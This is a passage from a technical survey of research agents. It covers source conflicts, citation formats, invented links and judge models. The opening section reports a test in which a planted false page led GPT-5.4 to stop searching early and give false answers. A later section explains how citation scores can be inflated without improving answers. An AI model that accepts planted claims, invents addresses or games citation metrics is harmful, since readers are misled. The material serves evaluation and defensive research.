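GPT-5.4 retrieved at least one true record in every task, with or without the false page. But when the false page was there, it made an average of 4.5 searches instead of 7.1, and it found a complete set of records in 16 tasks instead of 45. *DRNoise* describes the risk as

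P(false answer) = (1 − r) × δ₀ + r × δ₁

Here r is the chance that the agent finds evidence against the false claim before it stops, δ₀ is the chance that it gives the false answer without finding such evidence, and δ₁ is the chance that it gives the false answer despite finding it. More searching raises r but does not change δ₁. In two of the transcripts the researchers examined, the agent had already received a refutation and still gave the false answer.

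Stopping early can by itself cause many false answers. Suppose an agent needs four more steps to refute a false claim, has a 20% chance of stopping before each one, and accepts the claim if it stops. Even if it never misreads a record, it will give the false answer with probability 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%.

The researchers then changed the conditions for GPT-5.4. These figures come from single runs, in which the starting score was 12 out of 100:

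| Change | Correct with the false page |
|---|---|
| None | 12 |
| General instruction to verify what it retrieved | 28 |
| Two instructions to check summaries against the underlying records | 67 and 64 |
| False page presented as an anonymous forum post | 35 |
| False page presented as an official audit report | 12 |
| One set of records replaced by a page that states the true answer | 63 |
| All the original records in the prompt, with no searching | 91 |

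The last result shows that the model could usually recognize the false page as false when it had all the information available. The instructions about summaries worked best of the prompts, but the researchers knew what the trap was when they wrote them. The forum post also shows a limit to judging by appearance, since the model still switched to the false answer on 54% of the tasks it had solved.

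The test is deliberately harsh. Each task contains a false summary and no true one, so distrusting summaries always helps. On the web, a direct statement is often right and takes much less work to use than a chain of records. The agents also saw only 512 tokens of each result. *DRNoise* is therefore weak evidence of how often agents go wrong in ordinary use, but it shows that finding true evidence doesn't protect an agent that stops at the first page that answers the question.

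In *DeepStress*, Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet (2026) varied the quality of the evidence more broadly. They replaced the search tool with a model that wrote one document for each query, and controlled whether the document looked trustworthy, was relevant and had its facts right. They lowered the share of documents with each property, one property at a time, from 100% to 50% and then to zero. Across 12 systems and 400 questions, this produced 33,600 runs.

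Several small open-weight agents did not respond to signs that a source was unreliable. Search-R1 gave correct answers 78–80% of the time no matter how unreliable the documents looked. GPT-5 mini was more cautious when every source looked unreliable. At low reasoning effort, it declined to answer 22.5% of the time, up from 14.0%. At high effort, it searched until it hit the limit in 62.7% of runs, up from 32.0%.

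Caution did not improve accuracy in this part of the test, because the disreputable documents still had the right facts. Rousseau and colleagues think an agent shouldn't have to rely on a source that looks unreliable, so their own score gives partial credit for declining to answer. A user who wanted the answer might not think declining deserves credit.

False documents were harder to reject than irrelevant ones. SpiqaDR, a small agent for scientific search, declined to answer 38.0% of the time when every document was irrelevant, but only 15.2% when every document was relevant but false. When every document was false, GPT-5 mini at medium effort still got 60% right on one set of general-knowledge questions, presumably from memory, but every system's accuracy fell almost to zero on questions GPT-5 mini couldn't answer from memory.

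The systems in *DeepStress* are small or from the GPT-5 generation. Each search returned a single document, so an agent had to search again to compare sources. When half the documents were false, the true ones agreed with each other and the false ones generally didn't, so an agent that kept searching could use agreement to find the answer. Agreement no longer identifies the true pages when the false ones copy one another.

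### Resolving a disagreement or showing it

When sources disagree, an agent that only lists what each page claims leaves the reader to work out the answer, even though the agent has usually read more pages than the reader will. But if the agent picks an answer without mentioning the disagreement, it may pick badly, and the reader won't know there was a choice.

Showing every view also risks false balance, which *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) defines as presenting opposing views as equally credible when the evidence clearly favours one. The paper warns that interest groups can exploit the habit of reporting both sides to create doubt, and cites evidence that a false position can sway people even when a fact-check accompanies it. That is a good reason to leave out a plain error, such as the wrong *Prison Break* date. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) lists both one-sided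 presentation and false balance among the reasons participants gave for disliking AI responses.

The main reason to show the disagreement is that models still choose unreliably between sources. They can be swayed by repeated claims, and *DRNoise* shows that strong agents accept a direct statement over better evidence. If the answer reports the disagreement, the reader can catch such a mistake. One sentence is enough to give the rejected figure and the reason for rejecting it.

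The agent should probably resolve a disagreement between sources when it can point to evidence that explains it, such as a later count, a different population or a record that contradicts a summary. Otherwise, it should report the disagreement. It should also mention a resolved disagreement if the reader is likely to see the other figure elsewhere, or if acting on the wrong one would have serious consequences.

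The five categories group conflicting research with conflicting opinions and recommend a neutral summary for both, but conflicting research needs more care. Two opinions about unlimited vacation may deserve equal space, but a large trial deserves more than a few small studies, and a neutral summary that omits their sizes creates false balance. The answer should state how strong the evidence is on each side. A prompt in *Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026) partly addresses this by instructing the model to weigh the strongest evidence from both sides, not to accept a conclusion because a document is longer or more forceful, and to report disagreement only if the question is genuinely contested.

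An agent can also decline to answer. *EvidentialRAG* (Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha, 2026) describes a system that estimates how much the retrieved passages disagree, then chooses whether to answer directly, describe the conflict in its answer, or decline to answer. On a set of ambiguous questions, the system handled 51.2% of the conflicts correctly, compared with 35.2% for an earlier method.

### Resolving the four-day-week example

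Page B draws on page A, so the two count as one source for the 4% figure, and there is no majority in its favor. Page C is a separate source if the university did its own analysis, but the agent should check whether both evaluations used the same output records, because an error in those records would affect both.

A and C cover different groups, and one person could accept both, so they are complementary. A rough calculation supports this. Suppose that every department counts equally, that both pages measure output per hour, and that the council's 4% is exact. The average change in the other five departments would then have to be

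(17 × 1% − 12 × 4%) / 5 = −6.2%

Replacing 1% with the ends of the university's interval gives a range of −16.4% to +4%. The five departments may have done much worse than the rest or just as well, so the pages don't contradict each other, but they also don't show that the five did badly. The agent can use this calculation as a check, but it shouldn't report −6.2% as a finding.

The classification matters because each mistake produces a different wrong answer:

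| If the agent treats the difference as | It would answer | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A majority against one dissenter | Productivity rose 4% | It counts the council's result twice and drops the university's |
| Outdated information | Productivity rose 1% | It discards a valid result for 12 departments because C is newer |
| Conflicting research | Studies disagree about whether the trial worked | It invents a dispute |
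| Complementary information | Both figures, each with its departments | Nothing |

The user asked about the whole trial, so the answer should begin with the university's figure, citing C: "Across all 17 departments, productivity rose by an estimated 1%, and the data are also consistent with no change or a small fall." It should then give the council's figure, citing A: "In the 12 departments that completed the trial, output per hour rose 4%." The agent doesn't need to cite B, but it could help readers who have seen the news story by adding that press reports of a 4% rise refer to the council's figure.

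## Citation numbers and links, and how they break

When a reader clicks [3], a program looks up the number in a table and opens the page listed there. In a well-designed system, the model writes neither the number nor the address. OpenAI's *Citation Formatting*, a guide for developers, describes how this works:

1. The system gives each source an ID before the model reads it. For example, "turn0file1" is the second file from the first tool call, because both counts start at zero.
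2. The model copies the ID after the text it supports, between special characters that mark it as a citation. It can add a locator such as L8-L13, meaning lines 8 to 13.
3. A program finds these marks in the finished text and looks up each ID.
4. The program replaces each mark with a link.

The guide recommends citation marks similar to those OpenAI used in training, because the model makes more errors with unfamiliar formats, especially when it has little time to reason.

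The program assigns the numbers that readers see at the end. In the scheme that xAI documents for its Grok models, numbers start at 1 and go up in order, and a page cited again keeps its first number. Suppose one search found pages A and B of the four-day-week example and a second search found C. The answer cites C first, then A:

| Source ID | Page | Number in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| turn0url0 | A, council report | [2] |
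| turn0url1 | B, news story | None, because the answer doesn't cite it |
| turn1url0 | C, university evaluation | [1] |

Merging notes from several subagents is riskier, because if two subagents each number their own pages from 1, the lead agent receives two different pages called [1]. The safest approach is to give each page one ID when the system first fetches it, keep that ID in every note, and assign the visible numbers only once the text is final.

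Renumbering can also go wrong. To swap [1] and [2], a program might change every [1] to [2] and then every [2] to [1], which turns them all into [1]. The program has to make both changes in a single pass. Deleting a mark moves all the text after it, so the recorded positions of later marks become wrong. OpenAI's sample code therefore deletes marks from the end of the text backwards.

### Pages, blocks, sentences and characters

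An index can point to a whole page or to a place on it:

| Unit | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Whole page | Easiest for the model | The reader has to search the page |
| Block, such as a paragraph | Narrows the search and keeps some context | Can include irrelevant text or cut a sentence in half |
| Range of lines or sentences | Shows the exact evidence | Harder for the model to get right |
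| Range of characters | Lets software highlight the exact words | Points to the wrong words if the stored text changes |

OpenAI recommends blocks for most systems. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *LongCite*, preferred sentences because fixed-length blocks often begin or end mid-sentence. They numbered every sentence in a long text and had the model cite one sentence, as in [6], or a range, as in [6-8]. Small units don't guarantee precise citations, since GPT-4o cited about six sentences at a time when it could have cited one.

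Anthropic's *Citations*, a page of developer documentation, includes an example in which the model has to find the colour of the grass in a two-sentence document. The answer "green" comes with this record:

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| type | char_location | The position is a range of characters |
| cited_text | "The grass is green. " | The words in the source |
| document_index | 0 | The first document supplied |
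| start_char_index | 0 | The quote starts at the first character |
| end_char_index | 20 | The quote stops just before character 20 |

The record gives page numbers for PDFs and block numbers for text the developer has already divided into blocks. The end number is always one past the last item cited. Numbering starts at 0 for characters and blocks but at 1 for PDF pages, so a citation to page 5 runs from 5 to 6. It's easy to be off by one. An August 2025 guide from Anthropic to a related feature gives a citation to a single block as 0 to 0, where the *Citations* page would give 0 to 1. A program that follows the *Citations* page would treat 0 to 0 as an empty passage.

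Google and OpenAI also give character positions for web citations, but these are positions in the answer, not the source. In an example from Google, the record links characters 0 to 56, the answer's first sentence about Spain winning Euro 2024, to an Al Jazeera page. The range for the second sentence stops at 124, although the sentence runs to 126, so highlighting that range would miss the last two characters.

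| Format | Part of the answer | Place in the source | Quoted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, supplied documents | A separate piece of text | Characters, pages or blocks | Yes |
| Anthropic, web search | A separate piece of text | An encrypted index that the reader can't use | Up to 150 characters |
| Google, web search | A range of characters | The page only | No |
| OpenAI, web search | A range of characters | The page only | No |

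Google also documents a format with two lists. One holds the pages, and the other links each stretch of the answer to one or more positions in the first. The Google and OpenAI formats show which words a citation covers, but not where the evidence is on the page. Anthropic's format for supplied documents shows both which words a citation covers and where the evidence is in the document.

### Issued pointers and typed links

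If the model can cite only by ID, the software can reject any ID that isn't in its table. The address comes from the table, so the model can't misspell or invent it. In May 2026 Anthropic described its citations as "guaranteed to contain valid pointers to the provided documents". Its software also copies the quoted text from the source, so the model can't misquote it.

The guarantee applies only to the pointer, so the model can still pick the wrong ID or cite nothing. Anthropic tells developers who extract data this way to check that every value has a citation, because the system doesn't ensure it. The guarantee also depends on the lookup taking place. OpenAI's sample code tests whether an ID has the right form, but the developer has to add a check that the source exists.

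When a model types a link itself, it produces the address piece by piece, like any other text, so the address can look right even if it has never existed. Willison (2025) quotes a security rule for Anthropic's page-fetching tool, which opens only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, for instance in a user's message or a search result. The rule stops the model from opening an address it has made up, but the model can still type one into its answer.

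### Citing while writing or afterwards

A model can add the IDs as it writes or in a second pass over a finished draft. According to *C²-Cite* (2026), citing while writing needs only one pass but depends on the model following the format, whereas citing afterwards works with models that have no special training but needs more computation.

Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, compared the two approaches on four data sets, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for nearly every method. Each question came with a list of correct sources. Their citation correctness score combines the share of the model's citations that are on the list with the share of the list that the model cited. Coverage is the share of listed sources that appear in the response.

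The study's main comparison favours citing afterwards, which reached 75% coverage and 42% correctness on a set of open-ended questions, against 37% and 21% for citing while writing. But those two methods differ in more than timing. The closest match is between the plain versions that both searched for sources:

| Data set | Correctness, while writing | Correctness, afterwards | Coverage, while writing | Coverage, afterwards |
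|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE (open questions) | 31.9% | 34.0% | 34.0% | 62.0% |
| LongBench-Cite (long texts) | 16.7% | 9.3% | 57.7% | 78.0% |
| REASONS (scientific papers) | 28.2% | 27.2% | 80.2% | 81.4% |
| FEVER (fact-checking) | 76.9% | 67.1% | 70.2% | 75.4% |

Citing afterwards covered more of the listed sources every time, but its citations were more correct on only one data set. The coverage figures also need caution, because the study defines coverage almost exactly as it defines recall, the second half of correctness, yet on ALCE citing afterwards scored 27.7% for recall and 62.0% for coverage. Citing afterwards without any search scored 88.1% for correctness on ALCE, far above the version with search, which is odd because Saxena and colleagues conclude that search is the main source of citation quality.

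They also had two library staff check samples from every method. The cited evidence backed every claim in 78% of the answers with citations added afterwards, compared with 69% of the others. Made-up citations, or citations to sources outside the data set, appeared in 37% of the first group and 41% of the second. These averages include methods that didn't search at all, so they aren't estimates for a web research agent.

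In *LongCite*, the same model, GLM-4, cited in both ways. A judge model scored citation F1, which combines citation recall and precision, and rated the answers with the citations removed. The last column is

answer quality when asked to cite / answer quality when not asked to cite × 100%

| When GLM-4 cited | Text it used | Citation F1 | Relative answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| While writing | The whole text | 65.4 | 95% |
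| While writing | Sentences that matched the question | 79.1 | 79% |
| Afterwards | The whole text | 57.3 | 100% |
| Afterwards | Sentences that matched the answer | 62.8 | 100% |
| Afterwards | Blocks that matched the answer, then sentences within them | 65.8 | 100% |

With the whole text available, citing while writing gave better citations but slightly worse answers. Citing afterwards can't harm the answer, because the model doesn't change the wording. The 79.1 in the second row came with a large loss in answer quality, but much of that loss was probably due to showing the model only selected sentences. The loss also varied by model, from 14% for Llama 3.1 8B to 1% for Claude 3 Sonnet. Zhang, Bai and colleagues trained two small models on cited answers, and both gave better answers than versions trained on the same answers without citations.

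The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. On LongBench-Cite, which both used, citing while writing gave more accurate citations than adding them afterwards in each like-for-like comparison. Finding sources afterwards is also hard by prompting alone. In *GenerationPrograms* (2025), a model asked to find the sources of finished sentences had a citation F1 of 7.8, compared with 47.4 for a method that reconstructed how each sentence could have been built from the sources.

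These models are all old or small, so the exact figures matter little now. A web research agent would probably do best to write with IDs, which may record where each sentence came from, and then check for gaps in a second pass.

### Six common faults

| Fault | Example | Prevention |
|---|---|---|
| Shifted number | The model counts pages from 1 and the table counts from 0, so [1], meant for page A, opens page B | Use IDs that no one could mistake for a position in a list |
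| Duplicate index | Two subagents both use [1], so the number stands for the council's report and the university's evaluation | Issue all IDs from one place |
| Citation to an internal note | [2] leads to "merged note 4", a file inside the system | Reject IDs that have no public address |
| Unclear scope | A paragraph gives both the 4% and the 1% but has a single mark, for page C, at the end | Put a mark on each sentence that needs one |
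| Invented address | The link fits the naming pattern of the council's site, but the page never existed | Print only addresses from the table |
| Dead page | The council redesigns its site and the report's old address stops working | Test links before publishing and save a copy of each page |

The source list can also include the same page under two numbers, such as [1] and [4], which makes one source look like two. Another problem is citing internal notes, as some MS-Agent reports did when they cited the system's own files.

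Developers' prompts sometimes make it unclear how much text a citation supports. One sample prompt in OpenAI's guide has the model put citations at the end of the paragraph unless the paragraph is long. With only one citation per paragraph, readers and judge models have to infer how much of the paragraph it supports. Another sample prompt there puts citations at the end of the sentence they support, which is safer.

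### How many links are invented or dead

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested whether the web addresses in AI answers open. They counted an address as failed if the connection failed or the site returned any error except 403, which means the site refused access, usually because it blocks automated visitors. They looked up each failed address in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, and called it stale if the archive had a copy from any date, or hallucinated (invented) if it had none.

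They applied this test to reports on 100 research questions that other researchers had collected:

| System | Addresses | Did not open | Invented | Stale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 2,433 | 5.4% | 4.6% | 0.8% |
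| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 296 | 7.4% | 7.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o mini search | 402 | 8.7% | 8.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o search | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |

By this test, 3% to 13% of the addresses were invented, and 5% to 18% did not open. All ten systems are from 2025 or earlier, and OpenAI scheduled the two GPT-4o search models to shut down in July 2026.

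Together, the two deep research agents invented 10.7% of their addresses, and 16.2% did not open. For the eight search chatbots, the figures were 4.8% and 6.8%. But almost three-quarters of the agents' addresses came from Gemini, and OpenAI's agent had a lower invented rate than six of the eight chatbots, so the difference reflects Gemini's agent more than deep research in general. A typical report from Gemini's agent had about 113 addresses, about 15 of which the test classed as invented. Rao and colleagues suggest that an agent may blend patterns from several retrieved addresses into a new one, and that OpenAI's may avoid this by citing only pages it has visited. They couldn't check either idea without access to the systems.

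They also tested three models, two of them newer, on questions from experts in 32 fields. Of 168,021 addresses, 8.2% did not open. The rate was 4.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% for GPT-5.1 and 9.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. By field, it ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. However, the researchers took these addresses from the search tools' records, not from the citations in the answers. OpenAI's record lists every page the model consulted, including those it didn't cite. Readers may therefore have seen a different share of dead links.

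### Whether "invented" means invented

This test counts a real page as invented if the page has disappeared and the archive never saved it. Rao and colleagues acknowledge this but still describe their rates of invented pages as lower bounds, which doesn't follow, because counting real pages as invented raises the rates.

A rough calculation shows how much it could matter. Suppose a system never invents an address. To produce its results, the share of its dead pages missing from the archive would have to be

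invented rate / rate that did not open

For OpenAI's agent, this is 3.5 / 10.1, or 35%, and for the two Claude models it is about 38%. The archive's coverage is incomplete and uneven, so gaps of that size are conceivable, and most of the "invented" addresses from these three systems might once have been real. For Gemini's agent the figure is 72%, which is harder to attribute to gaps in the archive.

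The archive had no copy of any of the roughly 110 failed addresses from the four GPT models in the table. Rao and colleagues take this as a sign that the models wrote addresses without relying on search results. That may be right, but a rate of 100% could also come from an error in extracting the addresses. A stray bracket or tracking code at the end would turn a real address into one that no archive holds.

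Temporary failures can inflate the counts too. When the researchers reopened a sample of problem addresses in a real browser, 52% of those with connection errors belonged to working sites. The test also misses an invented address if the site blocks automated visitors, shows an ordinary page instead of an error, or has an unrelated page at that address.

An agent's developer can run a better test by checking whether the address appears in the agent's search and browsing records. If it does, the model didn't invent it, even if the archive has no copy of the page.

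### A tool that checks links

Rao and colleagues also released urlhealth, an 83-line program that a model can call to test its links. It labels an address as live, dead (a "page not found" error with an archived copy), likely hallucinated (the same error without a copy) or unknown. On 435 of the expert questions, three models used it to check their links and replace the bad ones:

| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.1 |
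|---|---|---|---|
| Did not open, before | 4.9% | 6.1% | 16.0% |
| Did not open, after (main result) | 0.8% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Labelled dead, after | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| Labelled likely hallucinated, after | 0.4% | 0.5% | 1.8% |
| Labelled unknown, after | 20.2% | 10.3% | 19.7% |

The main result is that fewer than 1% of links failed to open, 6 to 79 times fewer than before, but the detailed labels don't quite match this. For GPT-5.1, dead and likely hallucinated links add up to 2.4%, so the reported 0.6% seems to leave out the likely hallucinated ones. Some of the links labeled unknown are also dead. In the browser check, which covered addresses collected before the models used the tool, 8.5% to 13.5% of unknown links were dead, depending on the model. If the same shares apply here, about 2% of the final links from Claude and Gemini didn't work, and between 4% and 5% of those from GPT-5.1.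 That is still a large improvement for such a simple tool.

The tool's warnings help only if the model acts on them. GPT-5 nano, a smaller model, kept proposing addresses the tool had already flagged, and 48 invented addresses remained after up to 14 rounds of correction.

A working link doesn't show that the page supports the claim. If the answer says that output per hour rose 4% in 12 departments and links to page C, urlhealth will label the link as live, even though C gives only the 1% figure for all 17 departments. Rao and colleagues did not check whether the pages supported the claims before or after the corrections, so some replacement pages may open but be worse evidence than the dead pages they replaced.

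## Checking whether a source supports a claim

Finding out whether a page supports a claim means comparing the two, and the procedure is much the same for a person and a program:

1. Split the answer into claims, and rewrite each one so that it makes sense alone. "Their output per hour rose 4%" becomes "Output per hour rose 4% in the 12 departments that completed the trial".
2. Decide which claims need a citation. Statements about the world usually do.
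3. Work out which citations belong to which claim.
4. Obtain the cited page, preferably the copy that the agent read.
5. Find the passage that bears on the claim and read the text around it. Keep the passage, so that someone else can check the verdict.
6. Judge whether the page supports all of the claim, part of it or none of it. If none, note whether the page contradicts the claim or doesn't mention the matter.

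Here are the verdicts on four claims about the four-day week, each with a citation to page A, the council's report:

| Claim | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Output per hour rose 4% in the 12 departments that completed the trial | Full support | A gives the figure and the departments |
| Output per hour rose 4% in those departments, and staff took less sick leave | Partial support | A doesn't mention sick leave |
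| Output per hour rose 6% in those departments | No support (contradicted) | A gives 4% |
| Productivity rose by an estimated 1% across all 17 departments | No support (not mentioned) | The estimate is in page C |

A contradiction means either the answer or the page is wrong. If the page doesn't mention the matter, the claim may well be true and the agent may have cited the wrong page, as in the last row.

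Scoring schemes often don't distinguish a source that contradicts a claim from one that merely fails to support it. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) describes a large test at the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), an annual evaluation of search systems. The test uses the labels "full support", "partial support" and "no support", and defines "no support" as a completely irrelevant passage, so a page that contradicts the claim has no label of its own. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) labels claims as supported, inconclusive or contradictory, but merges the last two labels when scoring checking systems.

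### The "according to" test

The last step needs a rule for what counts as support. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) proposed putting "According to P" before the statement, where P is the source. If an ordinary listener would accept the resulting sentence, the statement is "attributable to identified sources", or AIS.

In their main example, a user asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and the system replies "he was 25 years old". The source gives his date of birth (25 February 1943) and the album's release month (November 1968), but not his age. The annotator first expands the reply into a full statement that names Harrison and the album, then applies the test. The statement passes because a listener can work out his age from the two dates.

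Other cases depend on what the listener knows. In one example, a source gives the running times of three films, and the statement is that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the listener has to know that these three films make up the trilogy, because the source doesn't include that fact. For some statements, the checker also has to know when the system wrote them. "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" was false in 2010 and is true now.

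Rashkin and colleagues' test deliberately ignores whether the source is right, so "According to page B, productivity rose 4%" passes if page B says so. Thakur and colleagues still used this test in 2024, when they suggested that their judge model try putting "according to the citation" in front of each statement.

### The formulas for recall and precision

Rashkin and colleagues relied on trained people. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, automated the check in a benchmark called ALCE. Their judge was an 11-billion-parameter model trained on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text implies another. Write φ(text, s) = 1 if the judge finds that the text supports statement s, and 0 if it doesn't. If statement sᵢ has the set of citations Cᵢ, then

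recall of sᵢ = 1 if Cᵢ isn't empty and φ(all of Cᵢ together, sᵢ) = 1; otherwise 0

Citation recall is the average over all statements that need a citation. The judge reads the cited passages together, so two pages can together support a statement that neither supports alone.

Precision has to allow for this too. A citation c on statement sᵢ is irrelevant if

φ(c, sᵢ) = 0 and φ(the rest of Cᵢ, sᵢ) = 1

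A citation is irrelevant if it doesn't support the statement alone and the other citations support it without it. For example, if a statement cites [2], [4] and [5], then [2] is irrelevant if it isn't enough alone but [4] and [5] together are. A citation counts as correct if its statement has a recall of 1 and the citation isn't irrelevant. Citation precision is the share of all citations that are correct. Two pages that each support the whole statement both count as correct, because Gao and colleagues didn't want to penalise writers who cite extra sources for an important claim.

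The rule can count two citations as irrelevant even though the statement needs one of them. Suppose [2] contains one half of a statement, and [4] and [5] both contain the other half. The judge can remove either [4] or [5] without losing support, because the other is still there, so it counts both as irrelevant.

Here is an answer with eight statements that need a citation:

| Statement | What its citations do | Fully supported? | Citations | Correct citations |
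|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two pages, each enough alone | Yes | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | Two pages, enough only together | Yes | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | One page, enough alone | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | Two pages that are enough only together, and one irrelevant page | Yes | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | Two pages, each enough alone | Yes | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | One page that supports half the statement | No | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | One page that contradicts the statement | No | 1 | 0 |
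| 8 | No citation | No | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 5 of 8 | 12 | 9 |

Recall is 5/8, or 62.5%, and precision is 9/12, or 75%. Some papers, such as *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models* (2024), combine the two into citation F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score here is 68.2%. F1 is closer to the lower of precision and recall than a plain average would be, so high precision can't make up for very poor recall.

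### Raising the score without improving the answer

A system could raise the precision of this answer from 75% to 100% by deleting the three incorrect citations. The reader would no longer follow a link to the wrong page, but the answer would still contain statements 6 and 7, one of which contradicts a page that the agent read. The system could also raise precision to 19/22, or 86.4%, by adding two more correct citations to each of the five supported statements, without telling the reader anything new.

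Recall is just as easy to raise. Splitting each supported statement into two sentences, with the citations repeated, gives 10 supported statements out of 13, or 76.9%. A system can also raise recall by making only safe, obvious statements or by copying its sources. Gao and colleagues tried using the top search result as the whole answer, cited to that result, and then using only its first two sentences. Both versions got almost perfect citation scores. ALCE detected the problem only because it also measures fluency and correctness. The full passage did not read like a normal answer, and the two sentences left out most of what the question asked for.

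Better citation support may not make answers more accurate. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest automatically measured citation recall. On a set of ambiguous factual questions, this raised citation recall from 73.6% to 84.8% and precision from 72.5% to 81.6%. Human raters confirmed that the citations had improved, so the gain wasn't just an artifact of the automatic measure. However, the share of expected short answers that appeared in the text barely changed, from 40.4% to 40.2%.

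### How often judge models agree with people

ALCE's judge matched people's verdicts 85.1% of the time for recall and 77.6% for precision. It gave only yes-or-no verdicts, so it couldn't recognise partial support. General-purpose models soon did about as well. *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models* (2023) reported an accuracy of about 85% for GPT-4 on answers from Microsoft's Bing, but warned that GPT-4 had also written those answers, which could have biased the result.

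Scores were lower on a broader test, *AttributionBench* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2024), which combined seven data sets. It scored judges by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "supported" and "not supported". A version of GPT-3.5 trained for the task reached only about 80%. Without special training, GPT-4 tended to accept too many claims. On questions written by experts in various fields, 32.8% of its verdicts wrongly accepted a claim and 8.0% wrongly rejected one. The researchers also examined a set of GPT-3.5's errors and found that more than 66% came from overlooking details, such as a number or an event, or from failing to draw a simple inference.

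These scores are calculated as if the human labels were correct, but many aren't. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, collected 1,749 examples from 14 benchmarks and had four models judge each one. When a model disagreed with the human label and three further checks approved its reasoning, two people reviewed the example. Of the 344 examples they reviewed, 117 had the wrong label (6.7% of the whole collection) and 159 were ambiguous (9.1%). The model was clearly wrong in the other 68.

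Some of the ambiguity came from missing context or unclear wording. In other cases the verdict depended on background knowledge, such as knowing that the "Red Devils" are Manchester United, or on rounding, such as whether "1000" is a fair report of "1000.3".

Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous examples changed the ranking of the judges. MiniCheck, a small model built for this task, dropped from second place to fifth. OpenAI's o1, with nine worked examples in its prompt, scored highest on the cleaned set, with a macro-F1 of 88.7%. But the researchers reviewed only labels that a model had disputed, which biases the cleaning in favour of models. Any mistake that the models shared with the original annotators also remains in the set.

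The TREC test compared GPT-4o with assessors from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) on answers from 45 systems. On 22 topics, the assessors chose among the three labels without seeing GPT-4o's choice, and they agreed with it 56% of the time. On 14 other topics, the assessors saw GPT-4o's label first, and agreement rose to 72%. Some of that rise probably came from assessors accepting a label they wouldn't have chosen themselves.

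The assessors made mistakes too, so the 56% is not GPT-4o's accuracy. For example, one assessor marked "no support" for a sentence stating that Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated, although the cited passage gives both ages. Thakur and colleagues had another person judge 537 of the disagreements again. Among those from the first set of topics, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the original assessor 31%. The assessors tended to miss information in the middle or at the end of a passage, and sometimes accepted a claim that they seemed to know from elsewhere. GPT-4o overlooked the ends of sentences, and often gave "partial support" to a passage that was only on the same subject.

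A second model, Llama 3.1 405B, agreed with GPT-4o far more than with the assessors. This could mean that GPT-4o was right, or that language models make similar mistakes. Asking another model to check a judgment may therefore be less useful than asking another person.

### When experts do the checking

Experts also make many mistakes when checking claims. Huang and colleagues recruited specialists with PhD-level training to check claims in deep research reports on questions the specialists had proposed. Among these claims, the researchers hid 143 with known answers, including 120 with a planted error such as a reversed cause and effect or a dropped qualifier. The experts judged 87 of the 143 correctly (60.8%), while marking every claim as unsupported would have scored 84%. Even if the experts wrongly rejected all 23 sound claims, they must have missed at least 33 of the planted errors.

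The experts did much better as reviewers. In three more rounds, they saw an AI checker's verdict and evidence whenever it disagreed with the current label, and decided which case was stronger. Their accuracy rose to 80.4%, 85.3% and then 90.9%. In the first of these rounds, the checker helped them correct 22.4% of the hidden claims and misled them on only 2.8%. Seeing the same claims again may also have helped, and the checkers became stronger in each round.

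The researchers' own checker, DeepFact-Eval, agreed with the final labels 83.4% of the time with GPT-4.1 and 87.2% with GPT-5. Older fact-checking programs, which match claims against search snippets, agreed 52.5% to 58.5% of the time. The comparison favours DeepFact-Eval, because two of the three checkers that helped revise the labels were versions of it. With GPT-4.1, DeepFact-Eval costs $1.16 a claim, or $116 for a report with 100 claims. Checking ten related claims together cut the cost to $0.21 each but lowered accuracy to 76.3%.

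DeepFact-Eval also has a broader scope than citation recall. It searches the wider literature, so it can reject a claim that the cited page supports if later research has overturned that claim.

### Ranking systems and judging single claims

Judge models are more reliable for comparing systems than for assessing a single sentence. In the 2024 TREC test, GPT-4o and the human assessors ranked the systems similarly, with a Kendall's tau above 0.79. (Tau is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated.) The 2025 test used a newer open-weight judge, gpt-oss-120b. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a reliable substitute for people when evaluating whole systems, but reports more variation on single topics.

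A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a judge is right 90% of the time, whether or not a statement has support. Then

measured recall = 0.1 + 0.8 × true recall

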